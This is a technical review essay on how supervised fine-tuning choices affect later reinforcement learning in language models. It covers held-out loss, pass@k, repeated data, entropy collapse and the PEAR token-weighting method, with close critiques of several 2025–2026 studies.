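For a large validation set, the expected SFT loss has two parts:

H(q) + KL(q ‖ π),

where q is the distribution of validation answers and π is the model. The first term measures how unpredictable the answers are, and no model can reduce it. Training can reduce only the second.

When all the models learn from the same source, q is the same for all of them and matches the style each was trained on, so a rising loss suggests overfitting. In the Llama runs, models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

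When models are trained on different datasets, a shared validation set favours the model whose training data it most resembles. Giving each model a validation set from its own data doesn't solve the problem, because the unavoidable loss, H(q), then differs between the sets. Suppose it is 0.40 nats per token for short traces and 0.50 for long ones. A model trained on short traces that is 0.10 above its minimum has a loss of 0.50, while a model trained on long traces that is only 0.05 above its minimum has a loss of 0.55. The second model has the higher loss even though it fits its own data better.

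Pass@k avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the final answers are right.

### Stronger supervised models that stayed ahead

Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached a more favourable view of the score after SFT. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on the models from the fifth and seventh datasets, and on DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of the same base model.

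After reinforcement learning, the stronger supervised model was still ahead, but by less. On AIME 2024, its lead over the model from the fifth dataset shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. On a programming benchmark, the lead fell from 5.5 points to 1.6, even though the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, a substantial gap to the DeepSeek model remained.

A lead of 1.6 points on AIME 2024 is barely larger than the measurement error. The researchers put the standard deviation of a score averaged over 64 attempts at 0.7 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0.

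The sampling temperature used in reinforcement learning also made a bigger difference than the stronger supervised model's remaining lead. Liu and colleagues trained the strongest supervised model at three temperatures. After the second stage of reinforcement learning, its AIME 2024 scores were 64.6 at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6 at 0.85 and 65.3 at 1.0. A badly chosen temperature could therefore have reversed the ranking of two starting models.

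These results conflict less with those of Kang and colleagues than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' stronger model had learned from more traces, including several different solutions to each problem. The reversals came mainly from repeating the same traces too often or choosing only short ones. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral more SFT examples, its scores rose both before and after reinforcement learning. How a supervised model reached its high score may therefore matter more for later reinforcement learning than the score itself.

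The NVIDIA study also shows why a short trial of reinforcement learning can mislead. Its first stage limited answers to 8,000 tokens and lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6, so a developer who stopped there would have rejected the model. After the second stage, the model scored 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a run that skipped the first stage. A short trial can show whether a model receives any rewards to learn from, but it is a poor way to predict which of two good models will score higher after full training.

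### When to switch from imitation to reinforcement learning

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied when to end the supervised stage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1, saved checkpoints along the way and ran reinforcement learning from many of them. To each run they fitted a curve:

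P(x) = S + (A − S) / (1 + (C/x)ᴮ).

S is the score after SFT and x is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited compute, C is the compute needed to achieve half of the gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Some fits also needed a small adjustment to the starting score. The researchers call A − S the model's plasticity, meaning how much it can still gain.

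They divided SFT into four periods by held-out loss. The loss first falls, then stays within 2% of its minimum during a stable period. They call the next period, when the loss is 2% to 10% above the minimum, mild overfitting, and anything beyond that severe overfitting.

Ding and colleagues recommend switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning in the stable period. They found that switching earlier gave worse results because the model lacked skills that reinforcement learning could not fully supply. Mild overfitting was tolerable, and on a dataset of easy problems the best checkpoint came from the mild overfitting period. Severe overfitting on the same dataset sharply reduced the highest performance the model could reach with reinforcement learning.

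Smaller tests on other models gave similar results. Llama-3.2-3B reached 70.4 when reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint in the stable period, and at most 65.5 when it started from earlier ones. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B. Ten times as much SFT compute raised its score after SFT from 75.7 to 78.6, but raised its best score after reinforcement learning only from 78.8 to 79.8.

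Training until the loss stops falling is not the same as training until the score is highest. The detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B show that in all five datasets, the checkpoint with the best score after SFT was not the one with the highest fitted ceiling:

| SFT data | Best score after SFT | Ceiling from that checkpoint | Highest ceiling | Score after SFT of the checkpoint that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
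| 1,000 traces | 74.1 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| 102,000 easy | 74.8 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 74.2 |
| 102,000 random | 75.7 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| 102,000 hard | 76.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 76.2 |
| 889,000 traces | 77.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 77.3 |

The fitted curves missed later measurements by 0.86 points on average, so the gaps in the first and last rows could be fitting errors. The gaps of 2.0 to 2.5 points in the other rows are harder to explain that way. Within one training run, the score after SFT is a poor guide to which checkpoint has the highest ceiling, but the table doesn't show that a high score is harmful. Choosing checkpoints at random would also miss the highest ceiling in all five datasets about a third of the time.

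Models fine-tuned on different datasets can have the same score after SFT but differ in how far reinforcement learning can improve them. SFT on 1,000 traces reached 74.1 with 2.3 exaFLOPs of compute (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ operations), while SFT on the full 889,000 traces needed 174.6 exaFLOPs to reach the same score. But the fitted ceiling for reinforcement learning was 76.4 starting from the first model and 81.0 starting from the second. The small dataset looked far more efficient only because the comparison stopped before reinforcement learning.

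The case against switching to RL early is less clear than the recommendation implies. On the full dataset, Ding and colleagues compare an early checkpoint, which had a ceiling of 80.7, with the best one, which had a ceiling of 84.0. But an even earlier checkpoint, trained with a twentieth of the best one's SFT compute, had a ceiling of 82.5. The ceiling fell and then rose as SFT continued, so these results don't support the rule that more SFT is better until the loss stabilises.

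A ceiling also assumes unlimited reinforcement learning. With 100 exaFLOPs of reinforcement learning, the fitted curves give scores of about 80.3 from the earliest checkpoint and 83.7 from the best one. The extra SFT therefore helps more than the ceilings imply when compute for reinforcement learning is limited. But starting from the best checkpoint takes about 798 exaFLOPs in total, compared with about 135 from the earliest.

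More SFT data reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning more reliably than longer SFT did. Models trained on the full dataset needed 8 to 16 exaFLOPs to achieve half of their possible gain, while those trained on 102,000 random traces needed 28 to 161. Longer SFT on the same dataset did not steadily reduce the compute needed.

Longer SFT also helped outside mathematics in this study. SFT on the full dataset raised the GPQA Diamond score by 30 points to 57.0. Reinforcement learning from a late checkpoint reached the same score, while reinforcement learning from an early one reached at most 51.0. Ding and colleagues suggest that other studies found SFT harmful to generalisation because they began with instruction-tuned models, which had more existing ability to lose.

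One of their results seems to contradict the limit on held-out loss described above. Across datasets, the lowest loss reached during SFT had a correlation of −0.92 with the highest ceiling, so this loss did help to choose between datasets. It probably helped because the researchers scored every model on the same 199 held-out traces, and because all the traces covered mathematics and came from DeepSeek-R1, so the differences in style that make such comparisons unfair were small. The result covers only a handful of datasets, which differed mainly in size and difficulty, and it would probably not hold for traces from different teachers.

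### Repeating a small dataset

Repetition looks much better in a study that ended with SFT. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave every model 51,200 updates, with one trace per update. Some models saw 51,200 different traces once, and others saw a few hundred traces many times. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and pass@n uses 16 attempts per problem on AIME and four on GPQA:

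| Epochs × traces | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B pass@n | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 63.8% | 29.1% | 50.3% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 12.4% | 37.6% |

Accuracy stopped improving at about the point when the model had memorised its training data. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using training token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranks first, to decide when to stop training. Repeating the data after that point did Olmo3-7B little harm, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to less than half of its peak.

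The two predictors that Kang and colleagues recommend give conflicting forecasts for these models. Repetition raised pass@n for Olmo3-7B, which suggests a better start for reinforcement learning, but it also substantially raised held-out loss and lowered entropy, which suggest the opposite. Kopiczko and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so their results don't show which forecast is right.

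Much of the benefit of repetition may come from learning to finish an answer. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so roughly 70% of the one-epoch models' finished answers must have been right, compared with about 44% for the 32-epoch models. The one-epoch models probably finished mostly on easier problems, so their higher rate doesn't show that they reason better. Reinforcement learning might also teach models to finish, in which case much of the advantage from repetition could disappear.

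InstructGPT's developers started PPO from models trained for two epochs, although longer training had improved human ratings. Ding and colleagues' results also give reason for caution, because the model trained on 1,000 traces improved quickly but had the lowest ceiling of the five datasets. A developer who plans to stop after SFT can reasonably follow Kopiczko and colleagues, but one who plans to continue to RL should keep several earlier checkpoints.

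### Choosing a checkpoint and paying for the checks

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from this work that developers should judge a checkpoint by its potential for further training as well as its immediate accuracy. When all the candidates were trained on the same data, Kang and colleagues propose first discarding any that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate, then ranking the rest by pass@k at a large k. When the candidates were trained on different data, they propose using pass@k alone.

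The developer also needs a few completed runs to calibrate predictions of how much reinforcement learning will improve a model. A fit to three of the 16 Llama models using held-out loss and pass@64 explained 86% of the variation among the other 13, while one using pass@1 explained 48%.

Stability can matter as much as the final score. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared reinforcement learning runs that started from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 collapsed, although the model had a higher pass@1 after 16 epochs than after 8. In the run from epoch 16, the difference between the probabilities computed by the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model was about five times as large as in the run from epoch 8. The researchers chose epoch 8 based on pass@k and the length of the model's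 answers.

Pass@k is also an imperfect guide. Aphale and Liu point out that two checkpoints with the same pass@64 can differ greatly in entropy, and pass@k may also misrank models trained with different SFT objectives. The choice of model also depends on which final score a developer wants. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning without SFT raised both.

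The checks take little compute compared with the training they can save. At up to five days per run on eight GPUs, Kang and colleagues' four runs from one supervised model could take 3,840 GPU-hours. One Llama run of three epochs on MATH's 7,500 training problems, with 16 rollouts per problem in each epoch, generates 360,000 rollouts. Measuring pass@64 on a 500-problem benchmark with 64 answers per problem takes 32,000 answers, or 9% as many. The test uses only about 2% as many arithmetic operations as the run, because it needs no gradients.

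Kang and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem to get steadier estimates, which quadruples those figures. Their seven benchmarks also contain many more than 500 problems in total. To reduce the computation, Kang and colleagues suggest estimating pass@k at a large k from fewer samples, especially for models that write long answers.

Held-out loss takes far less compute to measure than repeated sampling, because the model processes existing traces instead of generating new ones. Scoring 1,000 traces of similar length takes less than 0.1% of the operations in one of the Llama runs. A developer can therefore screen every checkpoint by held-out loss and use repeated sampling only on the few that remain.

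## Repeated training on the same examples in two coding models

Kang and colleagues found that eight epochs on the same examples gave a worse start for reinforcement learning than two. In June 2026, Aphale and Liu proposed that repeated SFT causes this kind of harm by making a model so certain of its answers that all the rollouts in a GRPO group earn the same reward, which stops learning. Longer SFT led to worse results in one of the two coding models they tested, but their measurements fit the proposed mechanism poorly.

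### One recipe for two models

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned adapters for the base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems, with short reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model, they varied only the length of SFT, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs.

Each checkpoint then went through the same 400 steps of GRPO on about 1,100 other problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. A rollout earned a reward only if its program passed every unit test. To make sure the problems gave a signal, Aphale and Liu kept only those that a checkpoint from the middle of the range had solved between 1 and 14 times in 16 attempts. They used three seeds, and every 50 steps they tested the models on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, with 20 answers per problem:

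| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
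| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning had the lowest peak during it, and the gap was much larger than the spread between seeds. Its peak also came earlier, at step 50 instead of step 250. The ranking did not reverse in this way for DeepSeek.

Training for more epochs increases both the number of updates and the repetition of examples, so the experiment can't show which caused the harm. A run with the same number of updates on new examples would separate the two effects.

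### From low entropy to no gradient

In the proposed cycle, long SFT first concentrates the model's probability on one way of continuing. The eight rollouts in a group then become nearly identical and earn the same reward. Once the success rate falls below the threshold of 0.083, most groups give no gradient, so the model cannot move back towards correct answers. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, then erode the model's ability further.

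The main evidence is one reinforcement learning run that started from the 5.8-epoch Qwen model. The model's pass@1 fell from 0.187 before the run to 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200. At a success rate of 0.020, 85% of groups would provide no training signal. DeepSeek's models started at more than four times the threshold, and the cycle never began in their runs.

### Problems with the proposed cycle

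Every Qwen model also started above the threshold, and the 5.8-epoch model was the furthest above it. The threshold therefore can't identify the bad starting models in advance, although Aphale and Liu say in their workshop abstract that it classifies both cases correctly before any reinforcement learning. In the full paper, they say more cautiously that the 5.8-epoch model crossed the threshold during training.

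A shortage of gradient also does not fit the timing of the fall in pass@1. About 60% of the fall came in the first 50 steps, when most groups could still provide a signal.

The drop in pass@1 more likely came from the updates themselves than from a vanishing gradient, which should only halt learning. Without a gradient, leftover momentum would fall below 1% of its initial size within 50 steps at the optimiser's usual settings. Weight decay would shrink the weights by less than a millionth over 400 steps, given the decay setting used for SFT and the learning rate used for reinforcement learning. The model also partly recovered, with pass@10 rising from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400, which would be impossible without a gradient.

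Identical rollouts also do not explain the wrong answers. A model that always gave the same answer to a problem would still solve the problems for which that answer was right, and its pass@10 would be close to its pass@1. But at step 200, pass@10 was almost nine times pass@1. With an average success rate of 0.020, pass@10 can be at most about 0.183, which requires every problem to have the same chance of success. The observed 0.176 is close to that limit, so the few successes must have been spread over many problems.

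The model's usual answer had therefore become wrong on almost every problem. A general fault, such as programs in the wrong format or answers cut off at the length limit, would produce this pattern. Counting the answers with these faults at step 200 would test this explanation.

The threshold also applies to a single prompt, but Aphale and Liu apply it to averages. From DeepSeek's average of 0.351 after one epoch, they calculate that 3% of groups would carry no signal. But that model's pass@10 was 0.838, so 16% of groups of ten would contain no success, and the share for groups of eight would be at least as high. Aphale and Liu had filtered the training problems, so those may have given more signal than these test problems.

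### A much smaller gap in the final evaluation

After training, Aphale and Liu tested the models again with 128 answers per problem. The Qwen results look very different from the peaks:

| SFT epochs | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

The gap between the one-epoch and 5.8-epoch models shrinks from 0.325 to 0.044, and the best starting point for reinforcement learning is now the 1.9-epoch model. Every Qwen model also finished reinforcement learning with a lower pass@10 than it had before. By this measure, training for 5.8 epochs and skipping reinforcement learning would have been best.

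Reinforcement learning may still have made the shallower models more reliable. The one-epoch model's pass@1 stayed between 0.276 and 0.335 during training, about twice its starting value. It may have learned to solve some problems more consistently while no longer solving others that it had solved only occasionally.

In the seed the paper describes in detail, the two models still scored about 0.78 and 0.33 in the tests at step 400 of training. In the final evaluation, averaged over three seeds, the first scored much lower, at 0.597, and the second much higher, at 0.553. Comparing peaks with final scores therefore does not explain the smaller gap. Using more answers per problem makes pass@10 more precise but should not raise or lower it. Some other difference between the tests, such as the sampling settings, may be responsible. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the direction of the Qwen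 result is more trustworthy than its size.

### A warning test that flags the best model

Aphale and Liu turn their account into a two-stage test. Before reinforcement learning, they flag a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. During training, they flag a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping there would save 62.5% of the planned steps. They set both limits using these Qwen models:

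| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL, one seed | Fall in entropy, steps 10 to 150 | Flagged | Final pass@10, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | No | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | Before RL | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both times | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | No | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both times | 0.553 |

The test flags the worst model, but it also flags the best one and misses the second-worst. Aphale and Liu report that their diagnostic improves final pass@10 by 0.090, which is the difference between the 1.9-epoch and 5.8-epoch models. But they chose the 1.9-epoch model based on its results after reinforcement learning. The one-epoch model had the highest entropy, and choosing it would have improved pass@10 by only 0.044.

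The entropy limit of 0.18 doesn't clearly apply to DeepSeek either. After 5.8 epochs, DeepSeek's average entropy was 0.185, and the published spread implies that at least one of the three seeds was below 0.18, but its average pass@10 still rose during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed no reversal even though its entropy had fallen by 54% during SFT, compared with 47% for Qwen.

In the Qwen runs, measuring entropy before reinforcement learning adds little to knowing how long SFT lasted. Across the five SFT lengths, average peak pass@10 fell with each increase in SFT epochs. The 3.8-epoch model had higher average entropy than the 1.9-epoch and 2.9-epoch models but a lower peak than both. Aphale and Liu conclude in their workshop slides that one entropy check predicts the outcome better than pass@k. Across the 15 runs, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with peak pass@10, compared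 with 0.57 for pass@64 and −0.75 for pass@1.

Aphale and Liu's entropy measurement may be too narrow. They measure entropy only where the answer begins, and during training they track the lowest value among five prompts. A model could open every answer in the same way and still write different programs. Jang, Lee and Kim, in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, trace the loss of variety to premature overconfidence at a few important decision points within an answer, which a probe at the first token could easily miss.

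### What the failed remedies rule out

Aphale and Liu tried two remedies, each with one setting and one seed. The first, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 during reinforcement learning, lowered peak pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461 for the 5.8-epoch model and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the one-epoch model.

A KL penalty was unlikely to restore lost variety, because it pulls the model towards the supervised model, which had already lost it. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove this for a simplified policy that chooses among several equally good answers. Training with the penalty keeps the answers' relative probabilities the same as in the supervised model, so it can preserve variety but not add any.

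The second remedy was label smoothing, which moves a small share of the SFT target's probability, here 10%, from the demonstrated token to the whole vocabulary. This raised the 5.8-epoch model's entropy, and its pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.187 to 0.600. But its pass@10 did not exceed 0.214 in any test during reinforcement learning.

Aphale and Liu call this a restoration paradox. They argue that smoothing raises entropy by moving probability from correct tokens to irrelevant ones. That should have lowered pass@1, but pass@1 more than tripled.

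The result is also hard to reconcile with the proposed cycle. At a success rate of 0.600, up to 98% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers, so this model started with high entropy and plenty of signal, yet it did worse than any other model in the study. Either something else damaged it early in training, or the tests before and during reinforcement learning measured different things.

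These experiments show only that neither the one weak KL penalty nor the one amount of label smoothing tested rescues the model. A lower learning rate or tighter clipping might still do so, so the workshop abstract goes too far in saying that the experiments rule out the reinforcement learning settings as an explanation.

### Falling entropy in successful runs

Aphale and Liu cite Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, for the claim that a model's initial entropy sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and no prior SFT. They found that one formula related the test score R to entropy H:

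R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The score rises as entropy falls, and most of both changes come early. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 brought 76% of the improvement and 73% of the loss of entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted final mathematics scores with an average error of 0.5 points.

The formula's limit, reached when entropy is zero, is b − a, which does not contain the initial entropy H₀. The model starts at a distance of a · (exp(H₀) − 1) from this limit. For the Qwen coding model's entropies, for example, the distance is 0.25a after one epoch of SFT and 0.13a after 5.8. If a and b stayed the same, the 5.8-epoch model would start closer to the same limit. SFT may change both coefficients, but as long as a is positive, the formula predicts a higher score as entropy falls. Falling entropy is therefore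 not enough to identify a failing run.

Cui and colleagues also derive why entropy falls. For a simplified policy, one update with learning rate η changes entropy by about

−η · Cov(log π, π · A),

where Cov is the covariance across possible actions, π is an action's probability and A is its advantage. Rewarding an answer that the model already finds likely makes it more certain, while rewarding a rare answer makes it less certain. If every advantage is zero, entropy stays where it is. In the 5.8-epoch Qwen run, measured entropy fell by 62% between steps 50 and 200, which suggests that the updates were still changing the model while its pass@1 collapsed.

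The best evidence that entropy matters comes from an experiment in which Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens, at most 0.2% of the total, that contributed most to its fall. The more successful of their two versions raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. But keeping entropy stable with a direct bonus did not improve scores, and using a KL penalty lowered them. Where the model remains uncertain therefore seems to matter more than its average entropy.

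### Low entropy and hard problems in POPE

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, January 2026) reports another case in which low entropy accompanied poor learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. Their method, like PrefixRL, has the model continue from the opening of a correct solution. After training with this method, the model solved 42.5% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

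For comparison, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same openings, followed by its own correct completions, and then ran reinforcement learning. Entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model could solve fewer of the hard problems than with POPE. They argue that correct solutions to these problems are already rare, so a model that keeps repeating similar openings almost never finds one.

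Higher entropy did not help either. Stopping SFT on human solutions early left the model with high entropy, but it could no longer write reliably in its own style or the solutions' style. In separate runs without SFT, an entropy bonus and looser clipping made entropy grow uncontrollably without making more problems solvable.

### Larger gradients after too much SFT

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs and then ran GRPO. The longer training lowered entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch model started with a slightly higher average on five mathematics benchmarks than the 2-epoch model (11.8 compared with 10.8) but finished with a lower one (17.5 compared with 20.0).

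The 32-epoch model's gradients were larger than the two-epoch model's throughout reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to a loss of plasticity. They think long SFT pushes some weights so far from the base model that even large gradients bring little useful change. The 32-epoch model still improved by almost six points, so very low entropy doesn't always make a model collapse.

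They repaired much of the damage before reinforcement learning by averaging the 32-epoch model's weights with those of the base model, then resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. Over eight benchmarks, including three outside mathematics, this lowered the average score before reinforcement learning from 10.0 to 5.4 but raised the final average from 14.9 to 17.5. Weight averaging alone raised the final average to 17.0, the same as for the two-epoch model. Dang and colleagues similarly averaged an early and a late SFT checkpoint, and got better results after GRPO than when they started from either one.

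### Testing whether entropy is the cause

Averaging weights changes other things besides entropy, so we can't tell from these repairs which change helped. Varying the sampling temperature would be a cleaner test, because it changes entropy without changing the starting weights. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 2%, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 changes them to roughly 95% and 5% and nearly doubles the entropy.

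To test whether low entropy causes the failure, researchers could run GRPO on the 5.8-epoch Qwen model at a temperature that gives its complete answers the same average entropy as the one-epoch model's. They could also lower the one-epoch model's entropy to match the 5.8-epoch model's. If low entropy is the cause, the two models' results should largely swap. If the 5.8-epoch model still deteriorates and the other still learns, the cause is more likely in the weights. Temperature also affects how often answers are right, so they would need to choose problems on which the success rates remain similar.

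The missing gradient needs to be tested separately as an explanation for the fall in pass@1. One test would replace every group whose answers all pass or all fail, as *DAPO* does. If the 5.8-epoch model's pass@1 still falls, a lack of signal is not the reason. Another test would switch off the rewards at step 50 and let the optimiser continue. If Aphale and Liu are right, momentum and weight decay should keep lowering pass@1. If pass@1 stops falling, the reward-driven updates were causing the decline.

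## Demonstrations the model would not produce itself

SFT can harm later reinforcement learning by repeating the same examples too often, or by teaching steps that the model would rarely take by itself. During SFT, the model learns to predict each token from earlier tokens written by another author, whereas during reinforcement learning it continues from tokens it generated itself.

The two kinds of context diverge quickly. If the model has a 99% chance of choosing the demonstrated token at each position, it reproduces the first 500 tokens of the demonstration in only 0.7% of its rollouts. In the others, it reaches a context the demonstration doesn't cover, where the remaining demonstrated steps may no longer apply.

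Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, to match a larger teacher's probabilities for the next token. In one version the teacher wrote the answers. In the other the student wrote them, and the teacher only supplied its probabilities at each position. The researchers measured the difference in two ways. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favours, and reverse KL penalises it for favouring tokens the teacher finds unlikely. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks:

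| Author of the answers | Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student | Forward KL | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Training on the student's answers worked better under both measures. Reinforcement learning with no preparation reached 61.7, which was better than one of the two versions with the teacher's answers.

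In a text-only experiment with Qwen3-8B, training the student on its own answers barely changed its average score before reinforcement learning (from 36.5 to 37.0) but raised its final average, after reinforcement learning, from 51.9 to 59.2. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers lowered the final average to 47.5. Before reinforcement learning, the original student and the one trained on its own answers had almost the same pass@64 (80.4% and 80.0%) and the same estimated share of mixed groups of eight (54%), so neither measure predicted the seven-point gap.

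This method, on-policy distillation, needs a teacher that can score the student's answers token by token. Developers who have only a fixed set of demonstrations need another way to reduce the mismatch.

### How PEAR weights each token

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the demonstrations but change how much each token counts. Their method, PEAR, borrows importance weighting from statistics. Let β be the teacher that wrote the demonstrations and π the model in training. For any quantity f that depends on the answer y,

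Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ β(y) · [π(y) / β(y)] · f(y).

The left side is an average over the model's own answers, and the right side is a weighted average over the teacher's. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. An answer that the model would write half as often as the teacher gets a weight of one half. The formula works only if the teacher could have written every answer that the model might write.

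Because a language model writes one token at a time, the weight of a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token:

Δₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / β(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The standard version of PEAR gives token t the weight

Gₜ = γ^(T − t) · Δₜ₊₁ · Δₜ₊₂ · … · Δ_T,

where T is the length of the answer and γ is a discount, set to 0.999. PEAR multiplies the token's ordinary SFT loss by this weight.

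The product includes only the ratios of the tokens after token t. It measures whether the model would continue as the demonstration does after writing t. If it would not, learning t takes the model to a point where the demonstration succeeded but the model may fail. A token to which the model gives low probability can still get full weight if the model would finish the answer in the same way, so PEAR can teach new steps.

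In a correct demonstration, the weight is also a noisy estimate of how likely the model is to succeed after writing token t. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, that probability is the model's average reward after the token. It equals the average, over the teacher's continuations, of the reward times the product of the later ratios.

This example has three tokens and, for simplicity, no discount or clipping:

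| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ratio Δ | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| PEAR, token weights | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PEAR, blocks of two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PEAR, sequence weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model assigns a higher probability to token 1 than the teacher does, so a method based only on that token would give it a weight of 1.5. PEAR gives it a weight of 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.17, because the model would probably not continue with tokens 2 and 3. Nothing follows token 3, so its weight is 1.

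The block version gives all tokens in a block the same weight, based on what follows the block. The sequence version weights every token by the product of all the ratios, including its own.

The product of thousands of ratios can become extremely small. For example, 4,000 ratios of 0.99 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁷·⁵. Zhang and colleagues therefore clip the logarithm of each ratio to the range −0.08 to 0.3, and the logarithm of the final weight to the range −10 to 5.

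These limits change the method considerably. In the example, clipping raises the ratios of tokens 2 and 3 to 0.92, so the weight of token 1 becomes 0.85 instead of 0.17. The sequence weight rises from 0.25 to 1.15, which gives extra weight to an answer that the model would write less often than the teacher. The discount multiplies the weight of a token 3,000 tokens before the end of an answer by 0.05, whatever the two models' probabilities are. In practice, PEAR is therefore only loosely an importance-weighting method. A run with the discount alone would show how much of PEAR's benefit comes from emphasising the ends of answers.

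### Rankings that changed on logic games

Zhang and colleagues first tested PEAR on automatically generated logic puzzles. Qwen3-8B supplied about 100,000 correct solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 base models on them with many different losses. They then ran the same GRPO on each and compared 19 models before and after. This table gives pass@1 for some of them:

| SFT loss | 1.7B, before RL | 1.7B, after RL | 4B, before RL | 4B, after RL |
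|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.5% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary, with a small KL penalty | 10.0% | 42.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary, only on tokens the model finds likely | 20.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| Gentler loss, only on tokens the model finds likely | 13.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| PEAR, token weights | 20.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 63.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model with the highest score before reinforcement learning ended with the same score as the model that started with the lowest score in the table. PEAR had the highest score after reinforcement learning at both model sizes, although it did not have the highest score beforehand at either.

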